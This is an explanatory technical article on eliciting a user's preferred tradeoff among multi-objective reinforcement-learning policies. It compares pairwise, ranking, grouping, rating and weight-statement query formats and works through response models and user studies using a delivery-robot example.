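# Query formats for eliciting tradeoffs between multi-objective policies

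## Choosing one policy when the user's utility function is unknown

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once, such as high speed and low energy use. Because the goals conflict, training can produce many policies, each balancing them differently, but a user usually wants only one. Engineers can find out which one through preference elicitation, which means asking the user structured questions about what they want. The system can ask the user to compare two policies, rank several, sort them into groups, rate them one at a time, or state how much each goal matters.

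### Policies and the Pareto front

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in every situation. The agent earns a reward on each objective at every step, and its return on an objective is the total of those rewards. The policy's value vector lists its average returns, one number per objective: V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]. Each r is the list of rewards from one step, E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

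These averages rank all policies when there is a single objective, but often can't when there are two or more, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains. For example, a delivery robot might have two objectives, speed and energy saving, each scored from 0 to 1. It has learned four policies, with scores written as (speed, energy saving): A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.7, 0.6), C (0.4, 0.8) and D (0.1, 0.95). A is the fastest and D saves the most energy, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer one over the other.

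One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, B would dominate a policy with scores of (0.6, 0.5), which would be slower and save less energy, so nobody who values both speed and energy savings would want it. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and all four of the robot's policies belong to it.

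Discarding the dominated policies can leave a long list. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) simulated 256 traffic-control settings for a busy area as part of a project with the city of Amsterdam. It scored them on 11 objectives, and 75 were not dominated. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the list can contain hundreds of solutions when there are five objectives, although most problems call for only a few final solutions and often just one. Some newer systems replace the list with one neural network that takes the desired balance between objectives as an input. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies this design to humanoid robots, and *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty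 Vehicles* (2026) applies it to trucks that trade off safety, time and energy. Such a network can change its behaviour without retraining, but someone still has to specify the balance.

### The utility function

A utility function turns a value vector into one number that measures how much the user likes it. If the system knew this function, it could run the policy with the highest utility. Users can rarely write the function down, so engineers often guess. They combine the objectives into a single reward, watch what the trained system does, and adjust the reward. Hayes and colleagues object that this process tests only a few of the possible combinations and that it gives engineers a decision that belongs to others, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. Guessing well is also hard, because doubling the reward for power output may not double the power.

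A good guess at the user's utility function may also become wrong as their preferences change. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants speed in an emergency and low energy use on an ordinary day. Learning many policies first and choosing one afterwards avoids retraining, but in *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) call the choice a major remaining challenge when preferences are unknown and shifting.

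The simplest utility function is linear, a weighted sum of the objectives. For the robot it is

u = w × speed + (1 − w) × energy saving,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on speed. Each policy is then best over some range of w. For A the formula gives 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.7w. For B it gives 0.7w + 0.6(1 − w), or 0.6 + 0.1w. A is better than B when 0.2 + 0.7w exceeds 0.6 + 0.1w, so when 0.6w exceeds 0.4, so when w exceeds 0.667. The same steps put the boundary between B and C at 0.4 and the boundary between C and D at 0.333.

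| Policy | Speed | Energy saving | Utility | Best when w is | Utility at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7w | above 0.667 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.1w | 0.4 to 0.667 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.4w | 0.333 to 0.4 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.85w | below 0.333 | 0.525 |

Suppose the owner's true weight is 0.5. Then B is the best choice and C is nearly as good, but the system starts without the weight or this ranking.

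A linear utility can overlook good policies. Suppose the robot had also learned a policy with scores of (0.62, 0.64). No other policy dominates it, yet no value of w makes it the best of the five. An owner who judges a policy by its weaker score would still pick it, because its weaker score is 0.62 and B's is 0.6. Hayes and colleagues describe mixing policies at random as a way around this. If the robot runs B on four days in five and C on the fifth, its average scores are (0.64, 0.64), at least as good as the new policy's on both objectives. That works for an owner who cares about averages, but mixing is not always acceptable. Their example is a doctor choosing a patient's medicines at random.

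### The query loop

Every query format follows the same loop. The system shows the user something, usually one or more policies, and uses the user's answer to update a model of their utility. It then uses the model to choose the next question.

The simplest version assumes that the user never makes a mistake. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps the set of all weights consistent with the answers so far. Each answer removes part of the set, and the next question is designed to shrink it quickly. In the robot example, the set starts as the whole range from 0 to 1. The owner prefers B to A, which leaves the weights below 0.667, and then prefers B to C, which leaves the weights between 0.4 and 0.667. B is best throughout that range.

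Real users slip, and under this procedure one wrong answer removes the true weight for good. The usual remedy is a response model, the assumed probability of each answer given the user's true utility. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, write the update as Bayes' rule:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × p(answer 1 | w) × p(answer 2 | w) × …

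Each weight starts with some probability, and each answer multiplies that probability by the chance that a user with this weight would have given it. Suppose all values of w are equally likely at first and the owner names the better policy 90% of the time. The same two answers as before now give B a 0.77 probability of being the best policy, instead of certainty. If the system repeats both questions and gets the same answers, the probability rises to 0.97. The second figure depends on the formula's assumption that errors are independent, but an owner who misread the display the first time may well misread it again.

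*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2026) uses a single estimate of the weights instead of tracking probabilities. After each comparison, it shifts the estimate by a small multiple of the difference between the two options' scores. This is quick to compute and copes with errors, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the estimate is.

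### Two models of utility

The weights in the linear model sum to one, so it has one fewer unknown than there are objectives, which leaves one unknown for the robot. Foschini and colleagues defend the model because optimisation software can handle it, which is often untrue of non-linear functions, and because psychological research on decision making lends it some support. The model fits best when objectives trade at fixed rates, like goods with market prices, and fits badly when an objective matters only up to a point. For example, an owner may need the battery to last until evening but have no use for more battery life than that.

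A Gaussian process utility model does not assume a weighted sum. For every possible value vector it gives an estimate of the utility and a margin of uncertainty, and it links the estimates, so that value vectors close to each other probably have similar utilities. In the definition that Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give, the utilities at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function sets the starting estimates. A second function, the kernel, sets how strongly the utilities of two points x and x′ move together, and a common choice is

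k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / 2ℓᵢ²).

σ sets how widely utilities vary, and ℓᵢ sets how far apart two policies must be on objective i before the correlation between their utilities falls substantially. With ℓ at 0.5 for both of the robot's objectives, the correlation is 0.77 between B and C and 0.09 between A and D. Evidence that the owner likes B therefore raises the estimate for C considerably, while evidence about A barely changes the estimate for D.

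Benavoli and Azzimonti recommend the model because it is flexible, works with little data and includes estimates of its own uncertainty. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of answers, but this hardly matters when a person gives twenty. A more practical weakness is that the basic model doesn't include the fact that more speed is better than less. Zintgraf and colleagues add this information by starting from a linear estimate with equal weights, and by adding imaginary answers in which every policy shown beats one with the worst possible score on each objective and loses to one with the best. In simulations with five objectives, both additions helped early on. Keeping the linear estimate eventually gave worse results than leaving it out, so they removed it after five questions.

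### Learning the weight or finding the best policy

Active query selection means choosing the next question based on what earlier answers left uncertain. Zintgraf and colleagues use expected improvement, which picks the policy with the largest expected gain over the best one found so far. A policy can score well because its estimated utility is high or because that estimate is uncertain. Another common rule, information gain, picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

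Reducing uncertainty about w is a different goal from finding the best policy. After two error-free answers, the robot's owner has settled on B, although w could still be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.667. Comparing A with C would narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.545 but would not change the choice. Estimating w to within 0.01 would take seven answers even if every answer halved the range. Ellis and colleagues note more generally that many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so questions that separate those weights can be wasted.

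*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) builds a method around this. From the policies that could plausibly be best, it picks the two whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question expected to reveal most about that difference. For example, a robot that fetches food can ask how much its user likes each of four items. Both of the promising routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn. In a harder test, a simulated swimming robot had to stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the method's policy fell short of the best one by 2.4 points, compared with 11.8 to 13.3 for three other ways of choosing questions, though the reward function it learned was not necessarily more accurate. But the method barely beat information gain in a driving task,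 and did worse than random questions in a few standard movement tasks. It also needed about 40 hours of computing for the swimmer, while the other methods took two or three, and all the answers came from a program.

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) generated small decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each and asked a simulated user whether a given reward was above some value. Their rule for choosing questions focused on rewards that could affect the choice of policy. On average, it found a provably optimal policy in under 100 questions, while 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. A rule that always halved the widest remaining range cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but was slower to reach a good policy.

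A system may benefit from learning more about the user's utility function than the choice requires. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that a better picture of the whole function helps a system pick better questions, even when the user wants only the best policy. This need not contradict Lindner and colleagues, because a system that starts with 75 policies has to learn something general before it can tell which are serious contenders. The set of policies may also change. If a software update gives the robot a new policy with scores of (0.55, 0.72), B beats it only when w is above 0.444. The two answers that settled the original choice are then no longer enough, whereas a system that had learned w itself could choose without asking anything more.

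The loop also needs a stopping rule. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, note that comparing every pair among 15 options takes 105 judgments, many between options that have no chance of winning. In their method, each answer also states how many times better one option is, and the questions stop once a loss of more than 5% is unlikely. In simulations, this cut the number of questions after the opening set by 11 to 36%. Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Decision Support in Multi-Objective Optimization*, end with a short menu of good solutions from which the user chooses.

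### Five kinds of question

The question at the centre of the loop can take five forms, shown here with answers that the robot's owner might give:

- A pairwise comparison asks which of two policies is better, and between B and C the owner says B.
- A ranking asks for several policies in order, which for this owner is B, C, A, D.
- A grouping asks the user to sort policies into ordered classes, for instance B as best, C as good, and A and D as bad.
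- An absolute rating asks for a score for one policy on a fixed scale, such as seven out of ten for B.
- A direct weight statement asks how much each objective matters, and the owner replies that speed and energy saving matter equally.

Query formats differ in how much information their answers give, how reliable those answers are, and how much time and effort they take. A ranking shows that the user prefers B to C, but not by how much. An accurate statement of weights would determine the user's preference between any two policies if their utility is linear. However, a person may find it easy to say that B is better than C and have little idea whether speed deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.7. Ranking four policies gives more information than comparing two, but it takes longer, and the user could have answered several simpler questions in that time.

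## Asking which of two policies is better

When utility is linear, each answer to a pairwise comparison gives one inequality. If the user prefers policy 1 to policy 2, then

w · (V₁ − V₂) > 0.

Here w is the weight vector, V₁ and V₂ are the two value vectors, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The weight vectors that make the left side zero form a plane, which separates the weights of users who prefer policy 1 from those of users who prefer policy 2. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer rules out the part of it on one side of a straight line. The delivery robot has two objectives, so each answer cuts the line of weights from 0 to 1 at a point.

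### Keeping the winner for the next round

In a common scheme that Zintgraf and colleagues describe, the winner of each comparison meets a new policy in the next one. For the robot's owner, who again makes no mistakes, this adds a third question to the two from the earlier example:

| Question | Answer | What the answer implies | Weights still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | B | w is below 0.667 | 0 to 0.667 |
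| B or C? | B | w is above 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.667 |
| B or D? | B | w is above 0.368 | 0.4 to 0.667 |

The third answer adds no information, because any weight above 0.4 is also above 0.368. B remains the choice, but the three answers don't show whether the owner prefers A to C or A to D. In the extreme case, the first policy shown beats every later one, and the answers show only that the others are worse than the first. A ranking of the same policies would also show the owner's preference between every other pair.

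The third answer is useful if the owner can make mistakes. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the third one raises the probability that B is best from 0.77 to 0.86, about as much as asking "B or C?" a second time would.

Choosing better pairs can also help. "A or D?" splits the line at 0.484, close to the middle, and the owner says A. "A or B?" then leaves the weights between 0.484 and 0.667. These two questions also lead to B, but they leave a range about a third narrower than the first scheme does.

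*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* summarises the usual criteria for a good pair. Both options should be feasible, neither should dominate the other, both answers should be about equally likely, and the cut should run across the longest dimension of the remaining set. Successive cuts can still be nearly parallel, which leaves the set long in another direction. The paper's method therefore makes cuts in rounds, with all cuts in a round at right angles to each other, which guarantees that the set shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round.

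That method first chooses where to cut the range of possible w, then constructs two options whose comparison makes that cut. A system with a fixed list of policies can cut only at values of w where two of those policies are equally good. The robot's four policies form six pairs, with cuts at 0.333, 0.368, 0.4, 0.484, 0.545 and 0.667. Even if the owner answered all six questions correctly, the answers would only narrow w to between 0.484 and 0.545.

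### Allowing for wrong answers

A constant error rate is unrealistic, because people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal. Two standard response models reflect this. In the probit model, which Zintgraf and colleagues use, the user compares utilities that each include a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing policy 1 is then

P(1) = Φ((u₁ − u₂) / (√2 σ)),

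where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve instead:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u₁ − u₂))).

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) calls β the reliability of the feedback. At β = 0 the user answers at random, and as β grows the answers approach the error-free case.

The two models usually give similar results. With β at 20, an owner whose weight is 0.5 picks B over C 73% of the time, B over A 88% and B over D 92%. The probit model with σ at 0.06 gives 72%, 88% and 93%.

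Response models also change which questions are worth asking. Suppose the robot learns a policy with scores of (0.69, 0.62), almost a twin of B. Comparing B with its twin cuts the line at 0.667, exactly where comparing A with B does, so the two questions are equally good if the owner never errs. With β at 20, however, the owner picks B over its twin between 40% and 55% of the time, whatever the weight. If all weights are equally likely at first, the answer gives about 0.005 bits of information about w, compared with 0.54 bits for A against B. (A perfectly reliable answer to a fifty-fifty question gives one bit.)

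*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that volume removal, a popular rule for selecting questions, can favour questions that are hard to answer or uninformative. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a user wants it to move, and all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely. It may ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which most people can't tell apart. The paper proves that the rule's ideal question compares a behaviour with itself. Each answer then has a probability of one half, whatever weights the user places on the objectives. The rule counts this as removing half the total probability, although the system learns nothing.

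They recommend information gain instead, defined as the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the user's expected uncertainty when giving it. A good question therefore has an answer that the system can't predict but the user finds obvious. They tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

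### The "about equal" answer

Some systems let the user say that two policies are about equal. The simplest model assumes a fixed threshold: the user names a winner only if the utilities differ by more than ε. An "about equal" answer then places the weights in a strip around the boundary,

|w · (V₁ − V₂)| ≤ ε.

An answer of "about equal" can be very informative when the two policies are very different. Suppose the robot's owner can't distinguish utilities less than 0.03 apart. A and D have utilities of 0.55 and 0.525, so the owner calls them about equal, which puts w between 0.465 and 0.503. B is the best policy throughout that range, so this one question about A and D is enough to choose B. The same answer about B and its twin would be useless, because their utilities are never more than 0.02 apart.

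Bıyık and colleagues use a gradual version. They add a minimum perceivable difference, δ, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − β(u₁ − u₂)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(1) × P(2)

With β at 20 and δ at 1, the owner comparing B and C chooses B 50% of the time, "about equal" 38% and C 12%. Without the "about equal" option, the owner would wrongly choose C 27% of the time.

In simulations with 100 artificial users, the third option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning, even when the system didn't know each user's δ. The drop in wrong answers was guaranteed because the artificial users followed the formula above. A more telling test compared using the "about equal" answers with discarding them. Using them improved learning in three of the four tasks and made little difference in the fourth, so these answers carry information.

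How much the "about equal" option helps depends on the shares of right and wrong answers it replaces. The formula above is equivalent to one that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, in which "about equal" replaces a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. When the owner does choose between B and C, the choice is wrong 19% of the time. Davidson's 1970 model instead keeps the ratio between the two policies' chances of winning the same as in a model without ties, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains. Under that model, the owner's remaining choices would still be wrong 27% of the time.

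Both models also assume that a tie means the two utilities are close. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that a missing preference in its data can equally mean that people didn't notice the feature. Similarly, a user who presses "about equal" because the display is confusing would mislead a system.

### An algorithm with a guaranteed number of questions

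Most of these methods choose good questions without guaranteeing how many they will need. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) provides such a guarantee. Its algorithm avoids the limits of a fixed list by mixing policies with a "do nothing" policy that earns zero on every objective. If the robot uses policy A half the time and does nothing otherwise, its expected utility is half of A's. Comparing such mixtures with policy B shows how many times better A is than B, which a single comparison can't show.

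The steps below apply the algorithm to the robot, assuming that refusing a delivery scores zero on both objectives and that the owner can't distinguish utilities within 0.01 of each other.

1. **Find a benchmark.** The system finds the best policy for each objective alone and asks the user to compare them, keeping the winner each time. For the robot these are A and D, and the owner chooses A. The benchmark needs a reasonably high utility, because later errors are measured against it. If ε is small enough, this step guarantees at least 1/(2k) of the best possible utility, where k is the number of objectives.
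2. **Build a basis.** The system adds policies whose value vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others. It looks for policies that differ as much as possible from those it already has, because similar ones would magnify errors in the last step. For the robot it adds D. This step needs no questions.
3. **Estimate the value ratios.** The system searches for the share of deliveries at which a part-time A is as good as D. Since A beat D, the share is below one. The owner prefers D when A handles 50%, 75% or 87.5% of deliveries, and can't tell the two apart at 93.75%. D's utility is therefore about 0.9375 times A's. The true ratio is 0.955.
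4. **Solve for the weights.** The ratio gives the equation 0.1w + 0.95(1 − w) = 0.9375 × (0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)), so w is 0.506. The system then computes the best policy for that weight, which is B.

This took five answers, whereas two were enough earlier, but the number of questions doesn't depend on the number of policies. It is at most on the order of k log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives, so it grows only slightly faster than k.

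The guarantee on the result's quality is weaker. The chosen policy's utility falls short of the best possible utility by at most an amount proportional to the cube root of ε, so making the guaranteed gap ten times smaller requires a user who can detect differences a thousand times finer. In the basic version, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A second version avoids this by ignoring directions in which the policies barely differ, but someone must set an extra parameter in advance. Shao and colleagues don't know whether the cube root can be improved.

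The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The system must know exactly how the environment responds to its actions, or first learn a model and accept the additional error. Utility must be linear. The user must have a fixed threshold and never pick the wrong policy, since one wrong answer sends the search in step 3 into the wrong half of the range and later answers can't correct it.

The mixtures may also be a problem with real people. If a robot refused one delivery in sixteen, many owners would object more strongly than the formula allows. Shao and colleagues suggest that the method could also find someone's ideal coffee, with water serving as "do nothing", but few people would consider half-strength coffee half as good as full-strength coffee.

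### What the user sees

Nobody can compare two policies written out as long lists of states and actions, so the system has to show the user something else. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) distinguishes methods that ask people to compare outcome vectors, as Zintgraf and colleagues do, from those that ask about policies or sets of trajectories, as Shao and colleagues do. A trajectory is the record of one run, such as one delivery.

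A table of average returns is the most direct display, and *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes it as what users typically look at when choosing from a Pareto front. It contains everything a linear utility depends on, but users may care about things the objectives leave out. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for finding differences in behaviour along the Pareto front that the objective values don't reveal. For example, two delivery policies could have the same scores for speed and energy saving while one of them drives much closer to pedestrians.

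Single trajectories are easier to picture, but they can misrepresent a policy. Shao and colleagues compare a policy that produces good or bad runs at random with one that always produces mediocre runs. Suppose the mediocre policy always earns 5 points, while the variable one earns 8 or 4 points with equal probability. The variable policy is better on average, with 6 points, but it loses half of all comparisons between single runs. If its bad runs earned 0 points, its average would fall to 4 and it would be the worse policy, but it would still win half the comparisons. A user's choice between one run from each policy therefore can't reveal which policy they prefer.

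Shao and colleagues' alternative is a weighted trajectory set: a few runs of the policy, each with a weight, chosen so that their weighted average return exactly equals the policy's value vector. With k objectives, k + 1 runs are always enough. For policy B, which scores (0.7, 0.6), the owner might see three deliveries:

| Delivery | Weight | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear roads | 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
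| Normal traffic | 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Long detour | 20% | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Finding such a set by listing every possible run could take exponential time. Their faster method starts with one-step runs. It extends each run by a step, reduces the collection to k + 1 runs with the same weighted average, and repeats until the runs are complete.

A random sample of runs would be simpler, but it could miss rare events. If a car crashes once in ten thousand trips, a sample of a hundred trips will almost certainly include no crash, and a user who cares only about safety will see no difference between policies. An exact set has to account for crashes if safety is one of the objectives. The user then has to judge a run with a tiny weight, which may also be difficult.

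Trajectory sets can also reveal preferences that the linear model can't represent. In another of Shao and colleagues' examples, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. Driving averages 54 minutes, so a user with linear utility who cares only about travel time should drive. Many travellers would take the subway to avoid missing a flight, and an algorithm that assumes linear utility would wrongly treat that answer as evidence about the weights. Shao and colleagues supported the format with proofs but did not test whether people can use it.

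### Explaining the question

Even a clear display may contain more than a person can attend to at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied whether telling users what to look for helps. In the experiment, a simulated robot arm carried a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The arm had already learned from demonstrations that taught one feature badly, either the distance to the laptop or the distance to the person.

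The experiment had a two-by-two design. The robot either kept its flawed initial beliefs or used an "informed prior", which discarded what it had learned about the badly taught feature. The questions came either with no explanation or with a message that named the feature the robot was unsure about and asked the user to focus on it. Twelve people tried all four combinations, answering ten comparisons per task for two tasks in each.

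Both changes significantly improved the reward function that the robot learned. Each alone helped about as much as the other, and the combination worked best. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. They reduced workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs | 24.7 | 17.6 |
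| Informed prior | 25.1 | 17.2 |

But when participants ranked all four versions, they did not significantly prefer the ones with explanations. One participant liked being the one to balance the features, and another was unsure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others.

These complaints point to a problem for eliciting tradeoffs. If the robot's owner looks only at speed, the robot can't learn from the answer how much energy the owner would give up for it. In the simulations, explanations helped early on when one feature was badly taught, but performance then declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. When the robot kept its original beliefs, explanations eventually gave worse results than ordinary questions. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's focus as the robot learns, though they have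 not tested this with people.

### Changing the scenario

A system can also make comparisons more informative by changing the situation in which the policies act. This changes their value vectors and moves the boundary between them. For example, if B scored (0.63, 0.45) and C scored (0.35, 0.77) on a hilly route, the boundary would move from 0.4 to 0.533, halfway through the range of weights that the owner's first two answers left open.

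*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this. The system draws several different weight vectors from its current probability distribution over the weights and computes the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reveal most about the weights. It repeats this in many imagined scenarios, with different road surfaces or object positions, and asks about the best pair it finds.

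Twenty-five people tested CRED and two alternatives on two tasks: moving a cup across a cluttered table and planning a delivery route. Each person answered six comparisons per task with each system. One alternative showed random trajectories in random scenarios. The other followed the robot's current best guess, with some random exploration, in a fixed scenario. The table gives medians, and accuracy is the correlation between the learned rewards and the true ones.

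| | CRED | Random scenarios | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, route task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its lead in accuracy over random scenarios in the table task. Random scenarios had also done well in the simulated route task, but people found the resulting trajectories harder to interpret. CRED's main drawback is computing time, because it has to search for trajectories within every scenario it considers. It also assumes the weights stay the same across scenarios, which could be wrong if the robot's owner cares more about energy on hilly routes because the battery might run out.

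Both 2026 studies told participants which behaviour to prefer. Merker and colleagues listed the task's objectives and showed examples of good behaviour, and Tung and colleagues asked people to avoid electronics on the table and asphalt on the route. This gave the researchers a correct answer to measure against, but it meant participants did not have to decide how much each objective mattered to them. People who are still forming their own preferences may answer less consistently, and neither study measured how much that would reduce accuracy.

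## Asking for a ranking or for groups of policies

A question about several policies at once can settle what the pairwise comparisons left open, such as whether the robot's owner prefers A to C. Zintgraf and colleagues describe three forms:

- A full ranking puts every policy in order from best to worst. The owner's is B, C, A, D.
- A top-k ranking orders only the best k policies and leaves the rest in one unordered class. With k = 2, the owner answers B, then C, then A and D together.
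- A grouping names a single best policy and sorts the others into ordered classes. The owner names B as best, C as good, and A and D as bad.

The last two answers are the same only because the robot has so few policies. With 20 policies, a top-2 ranking would leave 18 in one class, while a grouping might split 19 of them into eight good and eleven bad. The main reason not to ask for a full ranking is that the list may be long. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) cites advice to ask people about no more than seven options.

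### Adding one policy at a time

A user can build a ranking one policy at a time instead of ordering a long list at once. In Zintgraf and colleagues' system, the user starts with two policies, then inserts a new one that the system provides each round. The table shows this for the robot, next to the scheme that pairs the winner of each comparison with a new policy.

| Round | New policy | Ranking | Weights possible after ranking | Weights possible after comparisons |
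|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | B, A | 0 to 0.667 | 0 to 0.667 |
| 2 | C | B, C, A | 0.4 to 0.545 | 0.4 to 0.667 |
| 3 | D | B, C, A, D | 0.484 to 0.545 | 0.4 to 0.667 |

The ranking leaves less than a quarter of the range that the comparisons leave, and it narrows w as far as all six possible comparisons would. But each round takes more work, because inserting a policy into a list of three can take two comparisons, and inserting it into a list of 15 can take four.

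The user can also move policies that are already in the list. If the new order contradicts an earlier one, the system keeps both answers. Zintgraf and colleagues found that deleting the contradictions made no significant difference. The user extends a grouping in the same way, except that they put each new policy into a class or name it as the new best.

### Turning answers into pairs

Many methods for learning utilities accept only pairwise comparisons, so the system splits each answer into pairs, which statisticians call rank-breaking. A ranking of N policies contains N − 1 adjacent pairs. The owner's ranking gives three: B over C, C over A, and A over D. If the owner makes no mistakes, these imply the other three comparisons.

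A system can also use all N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for the robot. A top-k ranking gives k(2N − k − 1)/2 pairs, according to *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019). The owner's top-2 ranking gives five, which is every pair except A and D.

For a grouping with a best policy and two classes, C₁ and C₂, Zintgraf and colleagues compare the best policy with everything in C₁, and everything in C₁ with everything in C₂. The number of pairs is

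|C₁| + |C₁| × |C₂|,

where |C₁| is the number of policies in C₁. The owner's grouping gives 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 pairs: B over C, C over A, and C over D. They confine w to between 0.4 and 0.545, about half the range left by the pairwise comparisons but more than twice the range left by the ranking.

The number of pairs does not reliably show how much an answer reveals. Suppose a user sorts ten policies into one best, four good and five bad. The formula gives 24 pairs, while a full ranking gives only nine pairs of successive policies. But 2,880 rankings fit that grouping, so the full ranking is far more specific.

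### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of a whole ranking, without splitting it. It treats the ranking as a series of choices from a shrinking set: the user picks the best of all the policies, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If each policy has a strength s = exp(βu), the formula that Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, write out becomes, for the robot,

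P(B, C, A, D) = s_B / (s_B + s_C + s_A + s_D) × s_C / (s_C + s_A + s_D) × s_A / (s_A + s_D).

With two policies, this is the Bradley-Terry model. When β is 20 and w is 0.5, the three factors are 0.63, 0.63 and 0.62. Their product is 0.25, so the owner gives the correct ranking only a quarter of the time, although it is the most likely of the 24 possible orders.

Some mistakes matter more than others. The most likely mistake, with a probability of 15%, swaps A and D. A system that assumed error-free answers would then infer that w is between 0.4 and 0.484. This range excludes the true weight, but the system would still choose B. The ranking C, B, A, D has a probability of 12%, and no weight produces it, because C beats B only when w is below 0.4 and A beats D only when w is above 0.484. Only seven of the 24 possible rankings fit any weight, so a system that uses rankings needs a response model.

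Suppose all weights are equally likely at first and β is 20. After the ranking B, C, A, D, the model gives B a 0.96 probability of being the best policy. That probability is 0.80 after the grouping and 0.67 after the three pairwise comparisons. B comes first in all three cases. The extra certainty comes from the order of the losing policies, which narrows down w, and w determines which policy is best.

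The probability of a grouping is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that fit it. For the robot, these rankings are B, C, A, D and B, C, D, A, and their probabilities add up to 40%. The sum is slow to compute when classes are large, because ten policies in one class have 3.6 million possible orders. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, found a method whose computing time grows with the cube of the size of the largest class, excluding the bottom one, instead of with its number of possible orders. This matters more for large datasets than for one person sorting a dozen policies.

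### When pairs count the same evidence twice

Khetan and Oh also describe the Plackett-Luce model as a user ranking policies by impressions, each of which is the policy's true utility plus a random error. B's single error affects all three pairs that include B. If the user misreads B's score and wrongly puts it first, splitting the ranking into pairs turns that one mistake into three apparent wins for B.

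A system that treats the pairwise wins implied by a ranking as independent evidence becomes too confident, and the problem grows with the length of the ranking. When all the policies are about equally good, treating the six pairs from a ranking of four as independent overstates the ranking's information about the utilities by a factor of about 1.6. For the 45 pairs from a ranking of ten, the factor is 3.2. This problem doesn't arise if the user judges each pair separately, with independent errors.

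The overcounting makes almost no difference for the robot, because the list is short and most of the information about w comes from two pairs, C versus A and A versus D. Treating the six pairs as independent also gives B a 0.96 probability of being best.

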